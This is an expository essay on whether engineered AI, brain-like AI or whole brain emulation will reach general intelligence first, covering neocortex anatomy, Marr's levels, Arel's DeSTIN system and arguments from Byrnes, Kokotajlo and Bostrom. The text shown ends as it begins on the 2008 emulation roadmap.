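# Engineered AI and Reverse-Engineering the Brain: Which Comes First, and How Alike They Are

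## The routes to machine intelligence and the parts of the neocortex

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. The human brain is the one undisputed example of intelligence that broad, and people who hope to build AGI have long disagreed about how much of the brain they need to copy. Some would copy a whole brain into software, neuron by neuron. Others would work out the learning algorithms of the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain, and write programs that run them. The engineers who built nearly all the AI in use today take from biology only what helps. The dispute is about both which approach will reach AGI first and how much the engineered systems resemble the brain anyway.

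### From the closest copy to the loosest borrowing

Of the routes to machine intelligence, whole brain emulation copies the brain most closely. An emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's structure and causal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), outlined the procedure in an article for The Conversation. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices under an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would extract a map of the connections, and a large computer would run that map with mathematical models of each type of neuron. Bostrom thinks this would require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

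Brain-like AI borrows algorithms and leaves individual brains alone. Researchers would learn enough about how the brain computes to write code that does the same, without reproducing any one person's wiring. Bostrom's name for it is "neuromorphic AI", with "elements cribbed from biology" and no attempt at full biological realism. (Chip designers use "neuromorphic" for hardware with neuron-like circuits, which is a different matter.)

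Engineered AI is AI that people design and train for results, borrowing at most loosely from the brain. Older texts call it "synthetic" or "de novo" AI. Bostrom has no single name for it in his article. He describes a mathematical "top-down" path, on which programmers work everything out from first principles, and a separate path of brute computational force, for instance through genetic algorithms. Today's large neural networks fit the brute-force description better, because their builders choose a general design and a goal, then use a great deal of computing to work out the rest.

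In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Daniel Eth, a researcher at Yale, divided the routes into de novo AGI, neuromorphic AGI and whole brain emulation. According to Eth, de novo AGI needs computing hardware and AI research, while the other two need hardware and neuroscience. Neuromorphic AGI requires more conceptual understanding of the brain. Emulation requires more knowledge of the brain's details and presumably more hardware, because it has to simulate so many of them.

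These routes are regions on a scale, with many possible approaches between them. Eth places the simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, somewhere between neuromorphic AGI and emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's book, describes copying the brain "to various degrees" and adds that an AI with only a few key insights from the brain might be very unlike a human. Bostrom expects that a crude emulation, with a distorted and only roughly human mind, would come before a faithful one.

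### What "loosely resembles" can mean

Saying that a program resembles the brain explains little unless one also says in what respect. Researchers usually specify this with a scheme from the British neuroscientist David Marr, which *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* credits jointly to Marr and Tomaso Poggio. The scheme separates three levels at which one can explain any information-processing system. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* defines the computational level as what the system computes and why, which requires at least specifying which outputs go with which inputs. The algorithmic level covers the system's internal representations and the steps that transform them, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps (molecules, cells, synapses or networks).

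For example, an abacus, a pocket calculator and a child with a pencil can all compute sums. The abacus and the child both work in decimal digits and carry from one column to the next, so they are also similar at the algorithmic level. The calculator may work in binary, and the three are physically very different.

The routes to AGI differ in the level at which they copy the brain. An emulation copies the implementation, on the assumption that this also reproduces the algorithm and the computation. More precisely, it copies a numerical description of the implementation, since it runs on silicon instead of cells. Brain-like AI copies the algorithm but can use different parts to run it. Engineered AI only needs to match the brain in what it computes. For example, a program that names the objects in a photograph does roughly one of the visual cortex's jobs, but may not resemble it in any other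 way.

It may also go further, and here "algorithm" can mean either a network's finished representations or the procedure by which it learned them. Two systems could represent faces in much the same way after learning to do so by quite different rules, so evidence of similar representations is not evidence of similar learning.

The levels are separable but constrain one another, so anatomy can rule out algorithms. *Computational Psychiatry* notes that physiology could implement any given algorithm in many ways, yet some computations, such as integrals over many dimensions, may be so laborious for neurons that a brain has to approximate them. *Learning and Inferring Relations in Cortical Networks* (2016) constrained a model at two levels. At the computational level, its network of spiking neurons had to solve problems of relational inference. At the implementation level, it had to use biologically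 relevant wiring and learning mechanisms. The modules connect in both directions, as cortical regions do, so the network can start from whichever variables are given and infer the others, whereas a one-way network has fixed inputs and a fixed output.

One could object, as *Levels of biological plausibility* does, that "biologically plausible" is too vague a standard here. The paper rejects as incoherent the common idea that one privileged level makes contact with "true" biology. It recommends treating claims of biological plausibility as questions of model selection, where rival models are compared by how well they account for the data. That seems right as a procedure, but Marr's scheme is still useful because one has to say whether the models should account for behaviour, neural activity, or wiring.

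### The neocortex

The neocortex is the part of the brain responsible for "higher-order functions like sensory perception, cognition, and language" (*How uniform is the neocortex?*). In people it is a deeply folded sheet two to four millimetres thick, and it contains most of the cerebral cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons. The whole brain has about 86 billion neurons, most of them in the cerebellum at the back of the head.

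Most neocortical neurons are pyramidal neurons, named after the shape of their cell bodies. A pyramidal neuron has many short branches around its base and one long branch that extends towards the surface of the brain. These branches, called dendrites, collect input. A single fibre, the axon, carries output away. Where an axon meets another cell's dendrite, there is usually a synapse, a narrow gap across which the sending cell releases chemicals. The chemicals raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. If the voltage near the start of that cell's axon passes a threshold, the cell fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. A pyramidal neuron has thousands of synapses. Their strengths change with experience, and much of what an animal learns is probably stored in those changes. Dendrites pass current along and can also produce local spikes. Most of the remaining neurons are inhibitory,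 which means they make their neighbours less likely to fire.

Anatomists divide the neocortex into six layers, numbered from the surface down. Layer 1 has few cell bodies and consists mainly of dendrites and incoming axons. Cells in layers 2 and 3 send much of their output to other parts of the cortex. In sensory regions, layer 4 receives most of the input from the senses. Layer 5 contains large pyramidal neurons whose axons leave the cortex for the brainstem, the spinal cord and other deep structures. Layer 6 sends axons back to the thalamus, which relays most sensory input to the cortex. The proportions vary between regions; layer 4, for example, is thick in the primary visual cortex and thin or absent in the motor cortex.

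Signals also travel up and down through the layers. In many sensory regions, neurons stacked above one another respond to similar things, such as a touch on the same patch of skin or an edge at the same angle. Neuroscientists call such a stack a column, but they disagree about whether it is a real functional unit or only a convenient description. Some theorists propose that every region runs roughly the same learning algorithm on different inputs, a hypothesis called cortical uniformity.

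Connections between regions of the neocortex nearly always run in both directions. A textbook account of vision goes from simple features in small parts of the visual field to complex features in large ones, but many signals also travel back. According to *Probabilistic Graphical Models of the Visual Cortex*, it is misleading to think of vision as a one-way pipeline, and there is no conclusive evidence that the brain is organised as a hierarchy of features.

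The neocortex works with other parts of the brain. The thalamus, a pair of egg-shaped structures near the centre of the brain, passes on information from every sense except smell and exchanges signals with the whole cortex in loops. In *Reverse Engineering the Brain*, Albus (2008) therefore modelled each hypercolumn (a group of neighbouring columns) together with the part of the thalamus that serves it. The hippocampus, an older structure folded beneath the neocortex, is necessary for forming new memories of events. Small clusters of cells in the brainstem send chemicals such as noradrenaline, serotonin and dopamine across wide areas, and these alter how alert the cortex is and how readily its synapses change. A program that copied only the neocortex would lack all three, so its author would have to supply substitutes or show that it could work without them.

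### Artificial networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its basic element, the unit, takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f replaces negative totals with zero. In the comparison with a neuron, inputs stand for incoming signals, weights for synaptic strengths, and f for the threshold. But the unit has no dendritic branches and usually no spikes, and its output is a number. Units form layers, each of which feeds the next. These processing stages are unrelated to the six layers of the cortex.

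The weights start out more or less random, and training sets them. Engineers choose a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the output is, for instance how little probability a language model gave to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Backpropagation finds this rate for every weight by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. Researchers disagree about whether the brain has anything like it. Training a large model repeats the weight update over enormous amounts of data.

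Most of today's language models are transformers, whose distinctive part is attention. For each word or word fragment, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one word with the keys of the words it can draw on, converts the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", attention allows the representation of "it" to draw heavily on "trophy". The connections between words thus depend on the words themselves, whereas an ordinary layer applies the same weights to every input. The name comes from psychology, but engineers developed the mechanism to solve problems in translation and did not copy it from a cortical circuit.

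### A hard case

The convolutional network, for many years the standard design for recognising images, shows how hard it can be to sort systems into routes. In an early survey of deep learning, Arel, Rose and Karnowski (2010) explain the design using a network that reads handwritten digits. A small filter slides across the image and responds wherever a particular pattern appears, such as an edge at a certain angle. Its responses make up a "feature map". The network then shrinks each map, typically by averaging blocks of two by two pixels, so that small shifts in the digit's position have less effect. Further rounds of filtering and shrinking combine simple features into complex ones (in this example six maps become sixteen), and a conventional neural network then identifies the digit.

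Convolutional networks are partly biological in origin. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found "simple" cells, which respond to an edge in one place, and "complex" cells, which respond to a similar edge over a wider area. Arel and colleagues trace this simple-to-complex arrangement through several models of vision and find a similar organisation in convolutional networks. At the algorithmic level, then, the way a finished network processes an image somewhat resembles the way the visual cortex does.

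Other features of the convolutional network suggest engineered AI. It applies the same filter at every position, while neurons in different parts of the visual cortex each have their own synapses. Information moves only forward through the network, whereas the cortex also has feedback connections. Designers specify the pooling step by hand and train the network with backpropagation. On balance, the convolutional network belongs with engineered AI, though near the boundary, because its designers kept biological features only where they improved accuracy.

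Bostrom's wording, however, would allow much of ordinary deep learning to count as neuromorphic. Among the few things already known about the brain, he lists that it is a neural network, that it learns through reinforcement and that it handles perception in a hierarchy. A system with all three would have elements from biology without full realism. The neuroscience company Numenta has a much stricter standard. In *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, a talk at CBMM, an MIT research centre, Numenta's speaker says the company is "not interested in ideas inspired by the brain" and that such ideas can come after one understands how the brain works.

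Ideas also pass between neuroscience and engineering in both directions. Hassabis and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, describe neuroscience as a source of new algorithms and a means of validating old ones. If researchers find that the brain implements an algorithm that engineers already use, this is evidence that the algorithm could be part of a general intelligence. Such a discovery can also show that an existing program is more brain-like than previously known. Some projects deliberately combine the routes. Mizutani, Ueno and colleagues, of Japan's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, used a connectome (a map of neural connections) of the mouse brain to lay out a set of machine-learning modules, each of which corresponds to a brain region.

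### The exchange of 2009 and Arel's design

Speakers at the Singularity Summit, held on 3 and 4 October 2009 (Orban, 2009, *Singularity Summit 09 coming up in New York*), disagreed about which route would succeed first. According to Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil expected that by 2029 people would know how the brain works and have computers powerful enough to emulate it. Itamar Arel, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente, thought a synthetic approach could succeed sooner, given sufficient resources. Arel spoke of roughly ten years, Discover reported, and most of the audience disagreed. In 2006 Goertzel had promised a "positive Singularity" within ten years, and he now said seven were left, provided people really tried (The New Atlantis, 2009). Foresight Institute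 thought Kurzweil's route had one advantage, which was that the brain already proved it could work. Kurzweil expected more than a copy of the brain. In The New Atlantis's live report, he says that engineering the brain will bring an understanding of intelligence, but the reporter objects that replicating something at a low level need not reveal its higher-level structure.

The two camps were closer than their labels suggest, because Arel's own system, the leading "synthetic" entry of 2009, was modeled on the cortex. The New Atlantis wrote that the system, DeSTIN (Deep SpatioTemporal Inference Network), "mimics (which is not to say simulates)" the cortex. Arel, Rose and Coop (2009), in *DeSTIN*, presented it as one of a class of hierarchical systems made of common circuits, often with "cortically influenced" functions. *A world survey of artificial brain projects, Part II* (2010) classified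 it as a biologically inspired architecture.

DeSTIN is a pyramid of identical processing nodes. Goertzel (2011), in *A Novel Strategy for Hybridizing Subsymbolic and Symbolic Learning and Representation*, gives a clear account of it. The lowest nodes each watch a small patch of the image. Each node maintains a belief state, a set of probabilities over the patterns and sequences it has learned to distinguish, and passes this upwards as the input to the next layer. It also receives the belief state of the node above, as context. In the early version the update rule has two ingredients, which Arel and colleagues describe: how likely the current observation is in each state, and how likely each state is to follow the last one given the feedback from above. Put together in the usual Bayesian way, they give

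b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, c) b(s)

where b is the old belief, b′ the new one, o the observation and c the feedback. The node learns the first ingredient by clustering its inputs, without labels, and the second by counting how often one state follows another.

Several features of the system come from the cortex, or from a widely held view of it. One circuit repeats throughout, nodes work in parallel on local information, higher nodes cover larger regions of space and time and pass context down to lower ones, and the system learns from regularities in raw input. These similarities are all at the algorithmic level.

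Below that level there is almost nothing. A later version, from Young and Arel

*Recurrent Online Clustering as a Spatio-Temporal Feature Extractor in DeSTIN* (2013) replaces the table of state transitions with a simpler method. Each node joins its current input to its own previous belief and finds the nearest of a few dozen stored cluster centres. The winning centre moves to fit the new observation, and a correction for "starvation" gives neglected centres a chance to win. The new belief in each centre is proportional to the inverse of its squared distance from the input, after scaling by the variance in each dimension. With three centres at scaled distances of 1, 2 and 4, the beliefs come to about 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. The node contains no neurons, spikes, dendrites or inhibitory cells, and nothing that corresponds to the six layers. The description also omits the signal from the node above.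 Young and Arel justify the change on engineering grounds, citing simplicity, scale and ease of running on graphics processors or custom analog circuits.

A pyramid of 21 nodes learned from 15,000 unlabelled images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Eleven conventional neural networks, trained with labels, then classified the digits from the nodes' belief states with 98.71 per cent accuracy. This was comparable to the earlier DeSTIN and other leading methods of the time. The result shows that the design worked, but it doesn't suggest that its cortical features gave it an advantage. On a separate test of memory for sequences, accuracy fell exponentially as the sequences grew longer.

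DeSTIN's full design had three linked hierarchies, for perception, action and reward, but Goertzel reported in 2011 that its creators had built, or described in detail, only the one for perception. He thought the design was a fair analogy for the visual cortex but a weak one for the rest of the brain. Many other parts are less clearly hierarchical, and much of the cortex involved in thinking owes as much to the many-to-many wiring of the olfactory cortex as to a hierarchy. He found it plausible that mathematical reasoning or grammar would emerge from such a system, but far from convincingly demonstrated. He planned to keep DeSTIN for perception and connect it to OpenCog, a separate program that reasons with probabilistic logic over a network of symbols.

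## The case that engineered AI arrives before brain emulation

In 2009 Arel and Goertzel expected engineers to reach AGI before anyone could emulate a brain. There are four main arguments for that order. The first is that a brain circuit's function is usually far simpler than its mechanism. The second is that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it would already know enough to build brain-like AI. The third is an analogy with flight, since people built aeroplanes long before they could build an artificial bird. The fourth is that engineered systems are useful, testable and fundable at every stage, while a half-finished emulation may be of little use.

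The arguments about function and understanding mostly show that brain-like AI should come before emulation. They don't settle whether AI built without neuroscience would come before both. The comparison with aeroplanes and the argument about money support engineered AI more directly.

### Function and mechanism

The argument about function comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020). His main example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters that drives the muscles of the stomach. Neuroscientists have a map of its connections. But Byrnes quotes a passage from *The Idea of the Brain*, by the science historian Matthew Cobb, which reports that Eve Marder's laboratory still cannot fully explain how even small parts of the circuit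 work. In 1980 the neuroscientist Allen Selverston published an article that asked whether such circuits were understandable, and Cobb thinks the situation has only become more complex since. The same neuron can behave very differently in two animals, and it changes its composition and function over time. (Byrnes says he didn't check Cobb's references.)

What the circuit produces is a rhythm. A programmer who wants a rhythm can write one line:

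output = sin(2πft)

where t is the time and f the number of cycles per second.

Byrnes's other example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson designed in 1996 using artificial evolution, on a chip whose logic gates can be rewired by software. The circuit had to tell two tones apart. It did this with 37 gates and no clock, which seems impossible in theory. Some of the transistors were not working as on/off switches, and parts of the circuit seem to have influenced one another through electromagnetic fields or the power supply. Thompson did not attempt a full explanation in his paper. But an engineer who only wanted to tell the tones apart could time the gap between pulses and compare it with a threshold.

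Byrnes argues from these cases that some brain circuits probably work in ways that people will never, in practice, untangle, because evolution uses any physical effect that happens to help. But a circuit helps an animal only by exploiting some regularity in its surroundings, so he expects that people can understand the useful part of what it does and write ordinary code that does the same. An AGI needs only these useful functions, whereas an emulation has to reproduce the tangled mechanism.

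He is most confident of this for the neocortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine for predicting events and choosing rewarding actions. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he places most instincts. Evolution could have kept an instinct that helped in 500 situations our ancestors met and did harm in another 499, even if no simple description captures what it computes. This widens the gap between the two routes, because an emulation of a person would need that person's instincts and an AGI might not.

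One objection is that a rhythm is an unfairly easy case. The purpose of the lobster's ganglion is obvious from watching the stomach move, but nobody can briefly explain what a given patch of prefrontal cortex contributes to a conversation. Byrnes replies that the neocortex as a whole has a known job, so each patch must help with that job, for example by making predictions more accurate or searches more efficient. This is plausible, but it only identifies the kind of explanation to look for. Byrnes also senses that people already vaguely understand the neocortex's algorithms, though he calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the work to take centuries, but suspects they have in mind a full account of every mechanism.

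Byrnes also claims that the principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. A commenter objected that he was comparing algorithms in one case with a molecular wiring diagram in the other. Byrnes agreed that the human brain is far harder when both are compared at the same level of detail. By "human intelligence" he meant a known list of abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing technology, while a full account of the worm would have to cover every quirk that ever helped a worm survive, including some that matter once in a dozen generations. This clarification makes the claim reasonable but much weaker. A specified set of abilities is easier to engineer than a whole organism, but the human set could still be very hard.

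A more serious problem is that a mechanism can be easy to copy even if it is hard to understand. Byrnes himself says that for some systems there may be no better explanation than "we simulated it and that's what happens". Someone who can run that simulation has a working copy, even if they can't explain it.

Thompson's circuit ran differently on nominally identical chips, even though the wiring was copied exactly, because it relied on physical effects that the wiring diagram left out. A brain scan could also miss details that the brain relies on. But Thompson evolved his circuit on a single chip in steady conditions, so the process didn't select for a design that would work on other chips or in other conditions. Brains have to keep working through fevers, knocks and the death of cells, so a less exact copy may still work.

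*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) gives a better biological example. When young mammals suckle, cells in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release pulses of oxytocin, the hormone that makes milk flow. This function can be described in a sentence, but after the first experiments had made the problem clear, Gareth Leng and other researchers needed about twenty years to build a model in which the pulses arise from the properties of individual cells. The cells turned out to release oxytocin and other signalling chemicals from their dendrites, which the standard account treats as inputs. The researchers knew exactly which behaviour they were trying to reproduce and the cells were unusually accessible, two advantages that people trying to emulate a brain would lack for most of its cells.

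One commenter pointed out that if AI builders need to know only the brain's functions, psychology experiments might reveal them without any study of the brain. Byrnes doubts this, because he thinks experiments on adults mostly reveal what people have learned and experiments on infants mostly reveal instincts, while an AGI builder needs the learning algorithm. But engineers can also choose a target from outside the brain, such as predicting the next word, and let training find the program. If that is enough for AGI, then engineered AI also benefits from functions being simpler than the mechanisms that carry them out. Byrnes's examples don't show whether it is enough, because in all of them people already knew how to write the function down.

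### Understanding as a prerequisite

The prerequisite argument has two premises:

1. Emulation requires a detailed scan of a brain, hardware to run the model, and an understanding of the brain's learning algorithms.
2. Brain-like AI requires the same understanding and no more hardware, but it doesn't require a scan.

It follows that brain-like AI becomes possible no later than emulation does. Let S be the year in which an adequate scan exists, U the year in which researchers understand the algorithms, and H(e) and H(b) the years in which there is enough hardware for an emulation and for brain-like AI. The earliest possible dates are then

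emulation: max(S, U, H(e))

brain-like AI: max(U, H(b))

Since H(b) is no later than H(e), engineered AI can't arrive later than brain emulation. Emulation can at best tie, if the scan and the hardware are ready by the time researchers have the necessary understanding.

Most of the dispute is about the first premise. Byrnes defends it in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* by describing two programs. One is an enormous list of numbered neurons, each with its type and connections. The other looks like ordinary machine-learning code, with variables named, for example, "value function", except that its starting values come from a scan of someone's brain. He expects the list to fail when someone first runs it, and its builders would not know why. Until their simulation reproduces the right behaviour, they have "a bad model and no clue how to fix it".

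For example, an animal that falls ill a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food in future. New tastes set off two molecular changes in certain cortical neurons. These changes begin 15 to 30 minutes later, and one wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds would not be able to make sense of the data. Byrnes's plan is therefore for researchers to map a connectome, work out what the parts do, go back for whatever the scan missed, and only then attempt an emulation.

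Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who coined the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, now holds a related view. In a podcast interview, he said he used to stress how little researchers would need to understand, because a good enough scan and good enough models of the parts should add up to a working brain. He now calls this a bit naive because it assumes that researchers have collected the right data, derived the right parameters from it and put them in the right model, and each of these steps needs testing. To test a model of one man's hippocampus, they would first have to know whether the model behaved like a human hippocampus at all. Koene still thinks they would not need to understand everything about that particular man.

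But Koene's point is weaker than the first premise. To check a model of the hippocampus, researchers need to know how a healthy one behaves, such as which patterns of activity it shows during sleep or when an animal explores a maze. They could catalogue this behavior without being able to write a program that learns as the hippocampus does. Byrnes takes Koene to mean that understanding of the brain's algorithms will come before emulation, which is a fair reading of the interview. But the prerequisite argument works only if that understanding is also deep enough to build an AGI, and the need for testing doesn't guarantee this.

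Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion even though he thinks emulation needs no deep theoretical breakthrough. In his article for The Conversation, he predicts that emulation efforts would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a crude copy of a brain. Researchers who scan and model brain tissue would learn some of the brain's computational principles, which AI builders could combine with their own methods. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he goes further and says that a push for emulation might produce brain-like AI *instead of* emulation. Eth gives a reason why the spillover could come early. Builders of brain-like AI who don't understand some part of the brain can use a different algorithm that does the same general job, whereas someone copying a particular brain has much less freedom to improvise.

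How much spills over should depend on the kind of emulation research. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that projects such as connectome mapping may be an exception because they don't try to work out the brain's learning algorithm. A map of connections mostly records what one brain has learned and reveals the learning rule only indirectly. The essay also suggests that a copy of the brain's electrical activity alone, with no ability to learn, might be fairly easy to make and already useful. Making one wouldn't require understanding how the brain learns, so the first premise wouldn't apply. But it is doubtful that a mind unable to form lasting memories would count as AGI.

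The prerequisite argument fails if people can copy a brain without understanding it, as the economist Robin Hanson believes they can. They would then only need to know how each type of neuron and synapse responds to its inputs. If N is the year they learn this, the earliest date for emulation becomes max(S, N, H(e)). N could fall before or after U, so the formulas no longer imply any order. Bostrom's version would be weaker but still hold, because useful findings could still spread from a project that didn't strictly need them.

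Some people would avoid detailed neuroscience by copying behaviour. A commenter on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* proposed filling a laboratory with cameras and sensors, recording mice in detail, and training an artificial network to make a simulated mouse behave the same way. Responding to an earlier proposal of this kind, Byrnes objected that the copy would lack any memory that never came up during the recording. This objection seems decisive against using the method to preserve a particular person. The method may still produce a capable machine, but this would be more like training a language model on human writing than like emulation.

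Even if we grant both premises, the formulas give the earliest possible dates and leave out the time it takes to build anything. An emulation of an adult would start with everything that adult had learned, while a new brain-like AI would need training. So if a complete scan were already stored when researchers understood the brain well enough, the people building an emulation might finish slightly sooner. Byrnes thinks any period with emulations but no other brain-like AGI would last "at most a couple years", unless people kept their results secret or something stranger happened.

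None of this applies to engineers who use no neuroscience, because they need neither S nor U. The prerequisite argument gives no estimate of how long their research will take.

### Aeroplanes and artificial birds

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the history of flight to challenge a common argument about AI timelines. The argument is that the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient, that current AI lacks many of its features, and that evolution took a very long time to produce them. Kokotajlo thinks this is almost no evidence that advanced AI is far away. He imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s making the same argument about flying machines. The sceptic points out that birds flap their wings, sense tiny eddies through their feathers, and soar for long distances by means nobody has worked out. Aeroplanes flew without these features, even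 though they all mattered to birds.

His reasoning fits the odds form of Bayes' rule. To learn how much a fact should change one's mind, one compares how likely the fact would be on each hypothesis:

P(brains look complex | AGI is easy) ÷ P(brains look complex | AGI is hard)

If this ratio is close to 1, we learn very little from the fact. Kokotajlo argues that it is close to 1, because the brain would look the way it does even if a simple network ten times its size could match it. A brain ten times larger would use about ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. Childhoods ten times longer would give animals more time to learn but would also expose them to predators for longer. Evolution would therefore favour intricate, efficient designs that engineers with plenty of electricity don't need. Much of the brain's complexity may even contribute nothing to intelligence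 and instead make animals care about reproduction.

Kokotajlo guessed that engines with too little power for their weight had held back powered flight, and found that the Wright brothers' engine had a power-to-weight ratio close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for many engines of the period. The ratio improved over time, and flight arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that engine progress determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, while insight and experiment determined who invented it. He suggests that the corresponding variables in AI are the size of a network and how long it trains. Increasing both should make it easier to find a design that works, although enlarging a bad design won't by itself make it work.

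Kokotajlo allows that some appeals to the brain could be sound. A critic would have to show that AI really needs a particular feature and that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have enough computing power. He tries to make such an argument himself, based on the fact that people learn from far less data than AI systems do. He thinks it is a good argument but isn't persuaded, partly because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight required a bird's energy efficiency or control in the air.

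Kokotajlo uses the flight analogy to discuss how soon advanced AI will come, so applying it to emulation takes a further step. Emulating a brain corresponds to building an artificial bird, which would need the features that aeroplanes skipped. The theory of flapping flight is still incomplete more than a century after the Wright brothers. If intelligence is like flight, engineered AI should arrive well before brain emulation.

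Kokotajlo calls his comparison of intelligence to flight "weak evidence" and says he would like to see a study of other technologies that have a counterpart in nature. In some cases the copy came first. Photographers could copy a human face more than a century before anyone could generate a convincing one on a computer. Copying was easier because light carries all the relevant information from the face to the plate at once. Nobody has a comparable way to read the working state of a brain, and a photograph does not have to do anything a face does, so emulating a brain seems more like copying a bird than photographing a face. But the example does show that an engineered version need not come before a copy, because the order depends on how hard the original is to record.

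The analogy also assumes that people know which variables matter. With flight, they can check in hindsight. A sceptic could accept everything Kokotajlo writes about complexity and still doubt that size and training time play the same role in intelligence as engine power did in flight. The sceptic in Kokotajlo's imagined debate raises this doubt, and Kokotajlo leaves the full case for his chosen variables to later work.

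Writers also disagree about how much the aeroplane owed to birds. *Brains planes blimps and algorithms* says that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, formed simple models of lift, and tested them in wind tunnels. They kept the wing but not the feathers, and a full theory came later. The essay argues that the neural network is AI's equivalent of the wing, because it is a crude idea borrowed from brains and it worked before anyone had a theory of why. It compares hand-written programs, such as the early chess computers, to blimps, which owed nothing to birds and came about fifty years before the aeroplane.

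On this account, the history of flight supports borrowing loosely from nature over either copying it faithfully or inventing from scratch. Loose borrowing still counts as engineered AI in the sense used here, and AI has borrowed very loosely from the brain. Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". The analogy therefore gives some support to engineered AI over emulation, but it gives no reason to think that studying the brain more closely would be a waste of time, since the Wrights studied birds before they built their aeroplane.

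### Feedback and money

The argument from feedback is that engineers can improve AI by changing a system, measuring whether it got better, and keeping the change if it did. Training a neural network automates much of this process, since the loss gives a score and backpropagation estimates how each weight affects it. Once the system is in use, users' complaints and payments show the developers what to work on next. A program that does a tenth of what a person can do may be worth buying, and the income pays for the next version.

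An emulation project learns much less from its failures than an engineered AI project does. If its builders scan a brain, run the model and get only noise, the cause might be an error in the scan, an error in the model of one type of synapse, or the omission of a chemical that nobody thought to measure. Bostrom has suggested that an emulation could remain useless, like a brain in the middle of a seizure, until researchers corrected the last error and it suddenly became coherent. Such a project would have little to show its funders until near the end.

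Researchers could start by emulating small animals, first a worm, then a bee, then a mouse, and get feedback by comparing each emulation with the living animal. This would probably reveal most of the errors long before anyone tried to emulate a human brain. The financial problem is harder to avoid, because few customers need emulations of small animals.

Partial emulations may have other uses. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* presents them as tools for discovering how nature solves computational problems, so that people can use the solutions elsewhere. They could also let researchers run some experiments on a computer before trying them in living subjects, which would save resources in areas such as mental health research. These are good reasons to fund the work, but the first use is more or less the spillover that Bostrom describes. If emulation research succeeds in supplying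 algorithms to AI builders, it will speed up engineered AI.

Governments also pay for projects that yield little until they are nearly complete, such as the Human Genome Project. Eth cites the multi-billion-dollar US BRAIN Initiative, which aims to map the brain's activity. A shortage of private customers therefore needn't prevent the data from being collected. But Byrnes notes that people who want to emulate the brain and those who want to reverse-engineer it agree that the first step is to map a human connectome, so public money for brain maps also helps brain-like AI and doesn't favour emulation in particular.

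Engineered AI has a second feedback loop, between hardware and algorithms, that strengthens the first. According to Eth, better hardware lets researchers test algorithms faster and search for new ones by brute force, while better algorithms help engineers design chips. Faster computers help brain emulation researchers too, but those researchers are also limited by how quickly they can prepare tissue, scan it and measure living cells, and faster chips don't automatically speed up that work.

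Once emulation came within reach, buyers might also prefer modified copies of people to faithful ones. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that an employer would choose a worker with fast links to other software, a narrow focus on the task and no claim to moral consideration. Each alteration takes the product further from emulation and closer to brain-like AI. The discussion concludes that emulations would be obsolete almost as soon as they existed, provided they were easy to modify. It is uncertain whether they would be, because parts of a simulated brain might not work when removed or rearranged. The argument is mainly a reason to expect that any period in which emulations do most jobs would be short. It affects which technology arrives first only if investors foresee this outcome and decline to fund faithful emulation.

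The argument about feedback and money depends less on any theory of the brain than the other three do. It would hold even if emulation required no understanding of the brain, because a scan-and-copy project would still have few products to sell before it was finished. It also favours engineered AI over brain-like AI to some extent, since a half-finished theory of the neocortex is hard to sell. Its weakness is that steady improvement might not lead all the way to AGI. Engineers who follow measurable gains could find that their methods stop improving, and the money spent on those methods would have done little for the other routes. Byrnes's argument would then matter more, because the algorithms of the neocortex would be a natural place to look for whatever was missing.

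## The case for copying a brain without understanding it

People who expect emulation to come first think researchers can copy the brain's algorithms without understanding them. If they are right, emulation depends mainly on better microscopes and computers, and it could arrive even if the theory of the brain made little progress.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) gave this view its standard form in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford attended by Hanson and Koene, among others. They argue that emulation has a well-defined goal, which researchers could apparently reach by extending existing technology. They wrote that nobody has a clear measure of how far AI is from success.

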